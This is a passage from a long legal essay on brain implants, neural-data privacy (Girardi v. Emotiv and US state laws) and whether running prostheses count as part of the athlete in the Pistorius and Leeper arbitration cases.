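Some brain recordings resemble Compton's pacemaker data. Suppose a driver with epilepsy hits a pedestrian, and police get a warrant for the log of her seizure-detecting implant to find out whether she had a seizure before the crash. The log records an event in her body, so under *Schmerber*'s reasoning it isn't testimony, just as the alcohol level in a blood sample isn't.

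At the other extreme, if a detective questions the man with ALS and he answers through his decoder, his answers are testimony. The Supreme Court said in *Schmerber* that the privilege protects communications "whatever form they might take", so it makes no difference that a computer supplies the voice. His system responds when he tries to speak, so he can also remain silent by not trying.

The difficult case is a future decoder that could pick up words a person thinks but doesn't try to say. Suppose the police have a court order to run one while they question a man about a robbery, and a sentence appears on the screen although he says nothing.

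A prosecutor would call this physical evidence, because the electrodes measure electrical activity in living tissue much as a laboratory measures alcohol in blood. The suspect only has to sit there while software decodes the recording. The prosecutor could also quote *Brown*, where the judges said that blood reveals something incriminating only after a chemist has analysed it. A raw brain recording is likewise meaningless until a decoder turns it into words.

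The defence would start by comparing the decoder to a lie detector. If a racing heart counts as testimony because it indicates a thought, a sentence that states the thought must count too. The suspect didn't choose to produce the sentence, but the warning in *Schmerber* covered responses "whether willed or not". *Payne* also helps the defence, although the suspect in that case lost. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the officer had intruded on the contents of Payne's mind, and a machine that decodes unspoken words is built to do that. Unlike the thumbprint unlock in *Payne*, it also wouldn't work on an unconscious man.

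The defence has the better argument. The prosecutor's point about analysis would also apply to lie detectors, because someone has to interpret the chart, yet the D.C. Circuit treated those results as testimony. But the defence relies on remarks that a later judge could set aside, because neither court was deciding a case about a lie detector, let alone a brain implant.

A recognition test would divide the courts more sharply. In such a test, investigators show a suspect a photograph of the murder weapon, such as a knife, and look for a brain response that suggests he has seen it before. Although the response contains no words to decode, under the reasoning in *Brown* it probably expresses the thought "I know that knife", which makes it testimony. A judge who followed *Payne* might reply that looking at a photograph takes no cognitive exertion, though the response would still reveal something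 the suspect knows.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decoder's words are the user's or the software's. If the man with ALS attempted an unclear word and his system's language model guessed "gun", the software would have supplied the most damaging word in the sentence. Even if a court treated the output as physical evidence, it would need to know how often the decoder is wrong and whether it had been tuned to his brain.

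The Fifth Amendment may protect stored recordings least. Suppose the man's computers keep the raw signals from months of ordinary use at home. Nobody compelled him to make those recordings, so police who took them with a warrant might face no Fifth Amendment objection. If a better decoder appeared a few years later, they could run the old signals through it and look for things he had thought but never tried to say. The defence could argue that the compulsion happens when the signals are decoded, but the man wouldn't have to do anything, or even know about it. His main protection would then be the Fourth Amendment, and even a judge who thought heartbeat data was no big deal would have to decide whether a warrant should reach recorded thoughts.

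## Who controls the data a device takes from the body or brain?

Police with a warrant needed only a couple of minutes to download the data from Ross Compton's pacemaker. Patients can have much more trouble getting data from their own implants. Hugo Campos, an American with an implanted defibrillator, spent years asking for the readings it took from his heart. The defibrillator sent them to its manufacturer, and his doctor could see reports, but Campos could not get the data himself.

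Owning the defibrillator would not have helped him much, because the readings were on a company's computers. Green reports that manufacturers often cite cybersecurity when they restrict device data. That concern is reasonable if someone could use the radio link that carries the data to change how a device treats its wearer. It is much weaker when a patient asks for a copy of readings the manufacturer already holds, since sending a file doesn't give anyone access to the device.

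People with diabetes have built their own tools to get around these restrictions. Patients and parents of diabetic children created NightScout, an open-source application that stores and shares readings from a glucose monitor in real time. Others wrote software that connects a monitor to an insulin pump and partly automates the doses. They had to work out painstakingly how the devices communicated, because the manufacturers did not make the data freely available. Quigley and colleagues have argued for a Diabetes Data Rights Charter, which was due to launch later in 2026. It is meant to guide researchers and others in giving patients safe control of their data, but it can't force manufacturers to release data.

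American copyright law is another obstacle, because it forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a compilation of device data can count as such a work. In 2015, after Campos and others asked for it, the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for patients who read the data from their own implants. The exemption protects them from a copyright claim but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to hand over any data, so it mainly helps people who can intercept and decipher a radio signal.

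European law requires companies to hand over some of this data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand a copy of their personal data from an organisation that controls it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also lets the user of a connected product obtain data that its use generates, whether or not the data is personal. The user is roughly someone who owns the product, or has a contract to use it or a service linked to it. A manufacturer could argue that the user of a pacemaker is the hospital, which would again raise the unsettled question of who owns an implant. The Act does not cover information that a company has inferred from the readings with its own complex algorithms.

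The GDPR right covers only personal data, and it is debatable whether that includes data about how the device itself is working. The EU's Court of Justice interprets personal data broadly, as any information about an identifiable individual, according to Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. A manufacturer can argue that a pacemaker's battery voltage describes the product, not the patient. But if the manufacturer can link the battery to a named patient, the voltage shows how soon that patient will need another operation, so it looks like personal data. If the manufacturer pools the voltages of 10,000 batteries and removes every link to a patient, the result describes only the product. The distinction matters less under the Data Act, which covers both personal and non-personal data.

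### Girardi v. Emotiv

Guido Girardi, a doctor and former Chilean senator, took the San Francisco company Emotiv to court because it was storing recordings of his brain activity. In March 2022 he received an Insight headset he had bought from Emotiv online. The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) described the headset as a headband whose sensors collect data on the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity.

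Girardi accepted Emotiv's terms when he created an account and again when he installed its software. Emotiv recorded his brain activity and stored it in its cloud, but the free licence he had chosen did not let him export the recordings. Like Campos, he could not take a copy of the data he produced.

He brought an emergency action that Chileans can use to protect their constitutional rights. He argued that Emotiv had breached his rights to physical and psychic integrity, private life, freedom of conscience and property. He said hackers could steal his brain data, companies could trade it, and somebody could link anonymous recordings back to him. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research after a customer closed an account. He asked the court to make Emotiv delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users, and stop selling the Insight in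 Chile until it had done so.

Emotiv answered that Girardi had expressly consented and that the risks to him were hypothetical. It said that the Insight was not a medical device and that customers could withdraw their consent at any time. It added that Girardi had not asked it to delete his data and had not replied to its emails about this. The company also said that it stored research data anonymously, which made it statistical data that Chile's data protection statute did not cover.

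The Santiago Court of Appeals largely agreed. Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”*, explains that the court treated the dispute as a matter of contract and personal data. Girardi had agreed to the terms at each stage and had not shown a concrete threat to any right. The court dismissed his action in May 2023 but told Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days because the company had said it was willing to.

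On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It began with a sentence Chile added to its constitution in 2021. The sentence requires science and technology to respect people's physical and psychic integrity, and obliges legislators to give special protection to "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

The judges then relied on an older statute about scientific research on human beings, which requires a person's prior, express, free and informed consent. They held that Emotiv needed consent even if it made the data anonymous. Emotiv also could not infer consent to research from the terms Girardi had accepted as a customer. It needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research.

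The court also held that the authorities should examine a technology like this before companies may sell it. It found that Emotiv had breached two of the rights Girardi had invoked, integrity and privacy. It did not find that Emotiv had violated his property rights, so the ruling gives little support to the idea that people own their brain data.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the public health institute and the customs authority to assess the Insight and make sure its sale, use and data handling complied with the law. It did not order the new privacy policy or the halt to sales Girardi had asked for. Emotiv stopped selling in Chile anyway, according to Context's *Hands off my brainwaves*.

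### A landmark or a data protection case?

Girardi had helped write the constitutional text he relied on, and he bought the headset to test it. He was one of five senators who proposed the amendment, drawing on the work of Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. Yuste argues for new human rights, called neurorights, to protect the brain from technology. The original proposal included five neurorights, covering mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. Legislators had trouble defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts", so they passed a much shorter text, with no votes against it in either chamber.

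Yuste called the ruling "of extreme historical importance" and an opening for later cases. Rodriguez Astudillo (2024), in *Tratamiento de los Neurodatos en Chile*, also welcomes it, because the judges protected privacy and dignity before the legislature had set detailed rules. Some of the praise comes from people with a stake in the case. Bravo (2024) notes that Girardi and members of his legal team co-wrote a *Nature Biotechnology* article that called the case the first successful lawsuit of its kind.

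Pino Pino denies that the case was about neurorights at all. The judges mentioned the new constitutional text but never interpreted it or said what a neuroright is. The deletion order gave Girardi something Emotiv had already offered and the lower court had already ordered. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, go further and say the lawsuit was staged to win support for a pending bill. They complain that the court never decided whether brain recordings are personal data, or sensitive personal data, although existing law could have answered both questions.

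Bravo objects that the Supreme Court departed from the expert view of the health authorities. The health institute and the health ministry had both told the lower court that the Insight needed no authorisation for sale, but the Supreme Court said that Emotiv was selling it without all the relevant authorisations. The headset did lack the customs certificate needed for import, but the court didn't explain what the health authorities had got wrong. In Bravo's view, the judges treated a personal gadget, comparable to a smartwatch that records its owner's pulse, as a device for biomedical research.

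The critics are right that Girardi could have had his data deleted without any new right, but they undervalue the ruling on consent. Under the lower court's approach, a customer who clicks "I agree" has little basis left to object, whereas the Supreme Court required a separate decision about research. Treating somebody who buys a gadget as a research subject makes sense here because Emotiv itself said that it kept data for scientific research. The judges took this protection from an ordinary 2006 statute, which supports the critics' larger point that existing law can deal with brain data.

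The argument over whether new rights are needed extends beyond Chile. In *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, Spichak quotes the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, who thinks campaigners should test existing rights in court before demanding new ones. She warns that calling for new rights concedes that the old ones don't apply. Yuste replies that existing rights and privacy laws are inadequate. He also says some critics may receive industry funding, though the experts Spichak interviewed said they had received none from neurotechnology companies.

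### What about a score?

Emotiv stores brain waves, and its software turns them into measures of performance and "mental commands". *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a 2026 article from Stanford Law School, argues that Chilean law has no settled way to deal with such outputs. Chile's constitution protects information derived from brain activity, which seems broad enough to include a performance score. But it doesn't establish who should supervise the companies that produce these scores, or what a person can do about a wrong or intrusive one.

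In 2024 the health institute, which had seemed the most likely supervisor after the ruling, concluded that the Insight was not a medical device because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. That put the headset outside the institute's ordinary jurisdiction. A court could still act after someone complains, but no regulator is clearly responsible for checking a consumer product's inferences beforehand.

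Chile's Senate has passed a bill with detailed rules. Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to move again, but a committee of the lower house was hearing evidence on it in April 2026. The bill would bar neurotechnology for patients who can't consent. Belisario and colleagues report a serious medical objection to this, which is that some of those patients might have no way to communicate without a BCI.

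### Four American definitions

Between April 2024 and June 2025, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut each passed a law on neural data, meaning information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. All four laws treat it as a distinct and sensitive kind of personal information (Mathews, 2025, *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*). They differ in what they count as neural data, which companies must comply, and whether a company needs a person's consent first. The table gives the main rules as enacted.

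| State | What counts | Who must comply | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if the company uses or intends to use them to identify someone | Organisations with data on 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they also sell data | Company must get consent |
| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Businesses with revenue above about $26 million, or that trade heavily in personal data | Customer can limit some uses, but the company needn't ask first |
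| Montana | Information captured by neurotechnology or associated with neural activity, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Companies that collect or analyse it, whatever their size | Company must get express consent, and separate consent for some further uses |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | From July 2026, most companies that handle it, whatever their size | Company must get consent |

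The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. Data from a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand therefore falls outside Connecticut's definition, even if it reveals what the wearer is about to type.

Montana's legislators added neurotechnology to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act instead of amending a general privacy law, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*. This is partly why Montana's rules look different.

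California protects neural data less than its definition suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains that the stricter rules for sensitive information apply only when a company uses that information to infer characteristics about a consumer. A company that just stores brain recordings has to follow only the ordinary rules.

### Testing an attention score

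*Mental privacy*, by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, says that scalp devices sold to consumers can already infer attention and emotion. Suppose a student buys a headset to help her study. Each minute, an AI model turns her brain signals into an attention score from 0 to 100, and the manufacturer sells her average score to a company that advertises stimulants. The manufacturer is large enough for all four laws to apply.

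Montana's law fits best because a neurotechnology device captured the signals and the score is associated with neural activity. The manufacturer would have trouble arguing that the score is only a physical effect, like a dilated pupil.

California's definition probably covers the score too. It excludes inferences from non-neural information, but the score was inferred from neural information. The manufacturer could still argue that "generated by measuring" covers the recording but not a number a model calculated from it later. If the student wins that point, she must also show that the company was inferring a characteristic about her. A low average over several months looks like a characteristic, but a single score of 43 may not. Even then, California would let her restrict the use of the score but would not require the company to ask her first.

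Connecticut's definition raises the same dispute over whether a calculation is a measurement. The headset reads the brain, so the definition's restriction to the central nervous system weakens her claim only if the model also uses signals from her facial muscles. Colorado's law is the least likely to cover the score. The manufacturer already knows who she is from her account and uses the score to judge her attention, not to identify her. She could argue that the raw recordings would identify her, but coverage depends on what the company uses or intends to use them for.

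The plain wording of the Chilean constitution would cover the score, because the score is derived from brain activity. Her difficulty in Chile would be finding an authority to enforce that protection.

Now suppose the manufacturer drops the headset and calculates the same score from a laptop camera that films her eyes. California's exclusion applies, Montana's probably does too, and under the other two laws a video of someone's face isn't a measurement of the nervous system. The advertiser learns the same thing about her, but the neural data laws don't protect the video. General privacy rules may still protect it.

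Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticises neural data laws generally, arguing that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient because companies can infer a great deal about mental activity from other information. The legal scholar Nita Farahany would protect any biometric data that a company uses to infer a mental state. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) also favours rules based on use, arguing that they would protect basic research.

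Rules based on use would treat the two attention scores alike, which is a strong reason to prefer such rules. But they work best when legislators can predict the harmful uses. KFF Health News quotes Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asking what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect today. Someone worried about that would want to limit the collection of brain recordings, not only their use. A legislature could both restrict that collection and regulate inferences from any source.

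### New laws in 2026

Vermont became the fifth state with a neural data law in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. At the time, Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it. State of Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) reports that he signed two data privacy bills in September, so Delaware may now be the sixth.

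Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that proposals in other states differed on whether to include information derived from behaviour. A Virginia bill would have classified neural data as biometric data, like fingerprints. Proposed enforcement also varied. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists bills in Illinois and Vermont that would let individuals sue.

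Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy laws don't cover people acting as employees, so the student would lose their protection if her employer gave her the headset. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that California lawmakers were considering rules for brain data in the workplace in August. Employers could use devices like the headset to predict when people will be most productive.

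Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The MIND Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would mainly direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study neural data and recommend how to regulate it. Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an AI-written news report, described the bill as still awaiting action in April. According to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the FTC can already pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices.

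UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) explains that the recommendation sets a shared standard for governments but contains no enforceable prohibitions. The recommendation relies heavily on informed consent, which works badly for inferences. The student can agree to a recording of her brain waves, but she can't easily judge what a future model might infer from them. She may also feel unable to refuse if her employer is the one asking.

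### Data or part of the body?

Treating brain activity as data helped Girardi where the law on bodily injury could not have. An assault claim would have failed because he had put the headset on himself, it hadn't hurt him, and nobody had touched him without permission. Data protection law gave him a claim over recordings on a server in another country, and he didn't need to prove that Emotiv had damaged anything. It also gives people like Campos an argument for getting a copy of their data.

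The disadvantage is that people can sign away data much more easily than parts of their bodies. No court would enforce terms of use that gave a headset's manufacturer part of the customer's body. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, examined 30 user agreements from consumer neurotechnology companies, and Spichak reports that 29 gave the company rights that would allow it to sell the customer's brain data. A court that regarded brain activity as part of the person would have a reason to be more sceptical of such clauses. The Chilean judges came close to this when they treated the dispute as about psychic integrity as well as privacy, and refused to accept a customer's click as consent to research.

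Data law also deals mainly with what a device reads from the brain. A stimulator may change someone's mood while collecting little information, and a right to delete recordings wouldn't undo the change. The Chilean constitution covers such changes better than the American statutes because it protects brain activity itself, though Belisario and colleagues object to singling out one organ when rights belong to the whole person.

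Deleting data can itself be harmful. Girardi wanted his recordings deleted, but the man with ALS may need his so that engineers can tune his decoder. If a company closed his account and promptly erased the recordings and the tuned decoder, it might be following good privacy practice, but he would be unable to speak until somebody trained another decoder. A lawyer could argue, by analogy with the German ruling on stored sperm, that erasing the decoder injured him because the decoder was still meant to perform a bodily function.

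## Does a prosthesis count as part of an athlete?

Most people in these disputes wanted the law to protect a device they needed. In sport, the usual complaint is that a prosthesis works too well. If a runner's carbon-fibre legs are part of him, his speed on them is his own, but if they are equipment, officials can ask whether they give him an unfair advantage, as they would with a shoe.

The leading decisions come from the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. It hears disputes that athletes and sports bodies have agreed to send to it, often by accepting a federation's rules. Its decisions, called awards, bind the parties, and Switzerland's highest court can set them aside only on narrow grounds. But awards aren't state law, so an English judge deciding whether breaking a prosthesis is an assault would not have to follow one. Later CAS panels are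 also free to disagree with earlier awards.

### The Cologne tests

Oscar Pistorius, a South African sprinter, lost both legs below the knee as a baby and raced on curved carbon-fibre blades. Officials at athletics' world federation (then the IAAF, now World Athletics) noticed that he ran faster in the second half of one race, while the able-bodied runners slowed down. Their rules banned devices with springs, wheels or other features that gave the user an advantage, so the federation asked researchers in Cologne to test him.

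The researchers compared Pistorius with five able-bodied sprinters of similar speed. They calculated the forces at his joints from his movements, and measured his oxygen use and blood lactate over a simulated 400 metres. The blade lost 9.3 percent of the energy put into it, while a natural ankle lost 41.4 percent. According to McArdle (2008), the IAAF put the blade's mechanical advantage over a healthy ankle at more than 30 percent and concluded that Pistorius ran with less mechanical effort than able-bodied athletes. He also used about 25 percent less oxygen, though the IAAF did not rely on this when it banned him in January 2008.

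Pistorius appealed to CAS. Scientists on his side had tested him in Houston and found that he used oxygen at about the same rate as able-bodied runners and tired in much the same way. The Cologne evidence covered only the fastest part of the race, an obvious gap because Pistorius was slow out of the starting blocks. A blade can return energy but, unlike a calf muscle, can't produce any. Play the Game's *Pistorius appeal successful against IAAF ban* reports that Össur, which made the blades, objected that the researchers had analysed each artificial limb on its own rather than as an integrated part of the runner.

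In *Pistorius v. IAAF* (2008), the panel held that the IAAF had to prove that the blades more likely than not gave Pistorius a net advantage, after setting his losses in one part of the race against his gains in another. The IAAF had not asked the Cologne researchers whether they did, and it failed to prove it, so the panel lifted the ban.

The panel found only that the IAAF had not proved the blades gave Pistorius an advantage. The ruling covered only him and the blades he was then using. He ran the 400 metres at the London Olympics in 2012, as Littleton Chambers' *Prosthetics post Pistorius* notes.

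### Who has to prove it?

Blake Leeper, an American sprinter who is missing both legs below the knee, ran 400 metres in 44.42 seconds in June 2018, almost half a second faster than the qualifying time for the next Olympics. Two weeks later, officials told him that this and three earlier times did not count, because he hadn't shown that his blades gave him no advantage.

The federation's rule now banned any mechanical aid unless the athlete could prove that it gave him no "overall competitive advantage" over an athlete not using one. Leeper asked what tests he needed, and the federation took eight months to describe a procedure. The federation rejected his application seven months after he submitted it.

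Leeper appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which ruled in *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020). Under California's substitute-or-aid test, an artificial leg is a substitute for a natural one, but both sides in this case accepted that it was a "mechanical aid". The panel regretted that the federation had covered disabled athletes with a general rule on aids instead of writing one for them.

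The panel struck down the part of the rule that put the burden of proof on the athlete. The IAAF's own constitution prohibited unlawful discrimination, although human rights treaties didn't directly bind it as a private federation. The rule applied to everyone but in practice affected mainly disabled athletes, so the IAAF had to show that it was necessary, reasonable and proportionate. The panel accepted the aim of keeping competition fair but rejected the means, because an athlete had to prove a negative with expensive scientific evidence, under a procedure that no regulation laid down. The federation's experts even suggested that Leeper should have recruited Olympic-level runners, fitted them with devices that matched his blades, and studied them after a period of training.

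The panel also compared the rule with how the federation treated shoes and other technology. The federation had a written procedure for examining new shoes, which it aimed to finish within 30 days. For other technology, the federation had to prove that it gave an advantage. The panel could find no principled reason to treat a disabled runner's prosthetic legs more harshly, so it deleted the offending words and moved the burden of proof to the federation.

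### Compared with whom?

Leeper wanted the panel to compare him with other elite runners, but the arbitrators asked which ones. If the standard was the best runner in the world, any aid would be legal until its user became faster than everybody else. The arbitrators could find no principled way to choose a slower runner as the standard. Comparing Leeper's running with blades to his running without them would also have failed, because it would have made every running blade illegal.

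The panel concluded that the only workable comparison was with Leeper himself, "had he been born with fully intact biological legs". On this test, a prosthesis is allowed only if it does no more than make up for the disability. The federation read its own rule this way, although it admitted some tension with the wording, which referred to "an athlete not using such aid". The panel acknowledged that Leeper's hypothetical time was an informed estimate that could not be verified, and said that any material doubt should count in his favour.

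Leeper's main expert, Alena Grabowski, had led tests on him at the University of Colorado. Her team estimated that, compared with natural legs, the blades slowed him by 1.41 seconds while he accelerated and 0.40 seconds on the curve, or 1.81 seconds in total. His best time was by then 44.38 seconds, so the panel calculated that he would have run 42.57 on natural legs, nearly half a second under the world record. He would apparently have held the 100-metre record too. The panel thought it more likely that the blades gave him an offsetting advantage that the tests had missed.

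The federation's experts said Leeper's advantage came from his height on the blades. He stood 189.2 centimetres tall on them, while his Paralympic limit, called the maximum allowable standing height (MASH), was 174.4 centimetres. A longer leg lets the body travel further while the foot is on the ground, which increases speed. Peter Weyand and Matthew Bundle, who gave evidence for the federation, calculated that shortening the blades to the limit would cut Leeper's top speed from 11.4 to 9.8 metres a second and add about eight seconds to his time.

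Grabowski had left height out of her analysis because a study had found no link between blade height and speed. But the study had tested only five athletes, and the panel said that failing to find an effect didn't prove there was none. The panel accepted that Leeper ran several seconds faster than he would have on natural legs. The federation had done no tests of its own on him, so it proved its case partly with data that Leeper's scientists had collected. Although Leeper won the argument about the burden of proof, he still couldn't use those blades in the 400 metres at the Olympics or the federation's main championships.

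### How tall would he have been?

Leeper applied again with shorter blades, which were meant to make him 185.42 centimetres tall. World Athletics (2021) measured him at 184 centimetres, still 9.6 centimetres over his limit, and rejected the application. He could run in some other international competitions, but only with his results listed separately.

He appealed to CAS a second time and lost in June 2021. Under the formula, officials measure the athlete's thigh, upper arm, forearm and sitting height, multiply each by a fixed number, and add the results. They then add 1.91 centimetres to allow for normal variation (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2021).

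The formula's weights came from measurements of Caucasian athletes published in 2009, and researchers had checked the formula on small groups in Japan and Australia. Leeper is Black, and his lawyers objected that nobody had shown it worked for Black athletes of African descent. In *Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) Invalidates World Athletics Rule* (2020), a Winston & Strawn press release headed by an allegation of racial discrimination, they complained that the first panel had ignored this objection. According to Littleton Chambers, they had raised it in the press but not before the panel. World Athletics (2020) replied that the formula used the best available evidence and that nobody had proved African-American athletes had significantly different body proportions.

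The second panel considered the objection and accepted, on the evidence it had, that body proportions vary mainly with geographic distance and not with race. Limited evidence also suggested that the formula accurately predicted the leg length of Black athletes. But the experts on both sides agreed that it would be desirable to check this specifically, and the panel strongly encouraged the federation to do so.

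The panel was a little too lenient with the federation, which had the burden of proof. If a study of five runners can't show that height makes no difference, a lack of contrary data can't show that the formula works for everyone. The result is still probably right in Leeper's case, because the formula would have to be wrong by about 11 centimetres to make his new blades legal. The objection would be much stronger for a runner who was only two centimetres over the limit.

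The formula's history is another reason for caution. The federation's experts told the first panel that the previous version had overestimated height by seven centimetres. The Paralympic authorities adopted a stricter formula in 2018, and several runners had to shorten their blades because their estimated natural height had fallen, although their bodies hadn't changed.

Leeper had also appealed the first award to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which dismissed the appeal on 2 June 2021, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Sportlegis (2022) discusses one of the legal questions the appeal raised, whether the ban on discrimination applies between private parties as a matter of public policy. CAS issued its full second award in November 2021, and its record of the case, *2021/A/7930* (2021), lists no further appeal.

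### The rules since 2022

In March 2022 World Athletics adopted separate regulations for mechanical aids. The Spanish version, *Normativa de Ayudas Mecánicas* (2022), makes both parts of the first Leeper award written rules. The federation must compare the athlete's performance on the device with what the same athlete could have done without the disability or the device, and it has the burden of proving an advantage.

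Some athletes also benefit from a presumption that their device gives no overall advantage, though the federation can try to rebut it. A runner missing both legs qualifies for the presumption by staying at or below the height limit. A long jumper missing one leg qualifies only by taking off from the natural leg, and a thrower missing one arm qualifies only by throwing with the natural arm.

The new regulations are clearer than the old rule, but applying is still a burden. The athlete should normally apply 24 weeks before the first competition and pay most of the costs, except for tests the federation orders. World Athletics' *Book of Rules* still listed the March 2022 version in November 2026.

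### A body that never existed

Neither Pistorius nor Leeper had ever run on natural legs. The Leeper panel explicitly compared Leeper with an imagined version of himself who had them. The comparison in *Pistorius* was less explicit, but a slow start counts as a disadvantage of blades only in comparison with natural legs, which he didn't have.

Height is the easiest part of that imagined body to estimate, since the length of a person's lower legs can be predicted fairly well from the length of their thighs and arms. No similar formula predicts how fast someone would have been. With natural legs, Leeper might have trained differently or never taken up running. The two sides used the same laboratory data, but Grabowski estimated that Leeper would have broken the world record, while the estimate the panel accepted was several seconds slower than his actual times and nowhere near fast enough to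 qualify for the Olympics.

Leeper's lawyers offered a simpler baseline, his everyday height. In Winston & Strawn's *Blake Leeper Response To Court Of Arbitration For Sport (CAS) Decision* (2021), they pointed out that he stood 6 feet 1 inch (185 centimetres) in daily life, the same height as many other 400-metre runners. If his prostheses are part of him, that is how tall he is. The best answer is the first panel's point that a runner with prostheses, unlike other runners, can choose his height. A federation could respond by holding each athlete to his everyday height, but an ambitious sprinter might then switch to taller prostheses in daily life.

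The natural-body baseline is even harder to apply to a device that gives its user an ability no human body has. Blades replace legs, so officials can tell a runner to shorten them to a natural length. But suppose a blind 1,500-metre runner has a future brain implant that turns radar signals into a sense of where everyone around her is, including behind her. Comparing her with herself without the implant would be like comparing Leeper with himself on his stumps. Compared with a sighted version of herself, she might be worse at judging the kerb but know sooner when a rival behind her starts to sprint. No runner has ever had this sense, so there are no race results to show how much it helps and no normal human level to which engineers could reduce it.

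A sighted runner with the same implant would be a much easier case, because officials could switch it off and time her again. The blind runner would probably get permission under the 2022 regulations because the federation couldn't prove an advantage, though that might change if she started winning races.

The federation could instead ban the technology outright, which wouldn't require imagining a hypothetical body. It already does this with shoes. SATRA's *World Athletics introduces new shoe rules* reports that since January 2022 shoes may not contain "sensing or intelligent" technology, apart from heart-rate and cadence monitors. But a runner can change her shoes before a race, and a ban on the implant would also take away the blind runner's replacement for sight.

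## Could an AI system become part of a person in law?

No court has decided whether an AI system can be part of a person. A judge in a case about the blind runner's implant or the decoder used by the man with ALS would have to borrow tests that courts developed for wooden legs, artificial hips, dental gold and hair.

Some artificial limbs already contain software that adapts to the wearer by learning which muscle signals go with which movements, as Biller-Bomhardt and Ettl describe in *Prothesen und Human Enhancement*. A judge could classify an arm like that by looking at the arm, but classification is harder when the software performs most of a device's functions or runs somewhere else.

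### Five tests and four devices

Five facts about a device have mattered most in the rulings so far. Attachment decided *Bentham*, where the robber's finger was still attached to his hand, and it mattered again in the ponytail case. Charles Bodine's artificial hip fell outside Colorado's rule on wooden legs because it was inside his body. California's judges considered whether a device replaced a natural part. German and Austrian lawyers consider whether removing it would injure the wearer. The German ruling on stored sperm protected tissue that was due to return to the body.

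The table applies these tests to four devices. Two are speech BCIs that differ only in where the decoder runs. The third, which researchers have tried in people with severe depression, is a brain stimulator that detects signs of low mood and adjusts its pulses. The fourth is a pair of glasses with a camera and an AI assistant that tells a man with early dementia who is talking to him and what they discussed yesterday.

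| Test | Speech BCI, decoder on the implant | Speech BCI, decoder on a company's servers | Closed-loop brain stimulator | AI glasses as a memory aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Yes | Electrodes yes, decoder only by a data link | Yes | Only while he wears them |
| Location inside the body | Yes | Electrodes only | Yes | No |
| Replacement of a natural function | Probably, since it does the work of damaged nerves | Probably, for the same reason | Doubtful, since it corrects a brain that still works | Doubtful, since he still has some memory |
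| Harm on removal | Yes | No physical injury if someone disconnects the servers | Yes | No |
| Intended return to the body | Yes, if surgeons take it out for repair | Not the decoder, which was never in the body | Yes, if surgeons take it out for repair | Only in the sense that he puts them on again |

Moving the decoder from the implant to the servers changes four of the five answers, although the user speaks just as well and still could not speak without it. Engineers move it to get more computing power, a reason unrelated to the boundaries of a person. Register (2025), in *The Depth of the Body*, explains that decoders need more power than a small implant can easily supply, so some implants already send their signals to outside hardware. Decoders will probably need even more as users try to control several things at once, such as two robotic arms.

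The real system used by the man with ALS falls between the first two columns because his decoder runs on a cart in his home. He depends on it to talk and to do his job, but that dependence isn't a factor in any of the five tests. California's judges came closest to making it one in the case of John Driscoll's artificial leg, but they later dropped that reasoning in the case about glasses.

The stimulator passes the physical tests as easily as an artificial hip, though it can change how its user feels about everything. The AI glasses do worst. Under the Californian test they would be an aid even with ordinary lenses, and the man's lawyer would have to argue that they had replaced his lost memory.

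### Otto's notebook

One philosophical theory reaches almost the opposite result. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, who wants to visit the same museum, remembers the address without help. Most people would say that Inga knew where the museum was before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also knew before he opened the notebook, because it does the same job as Inga's memory.

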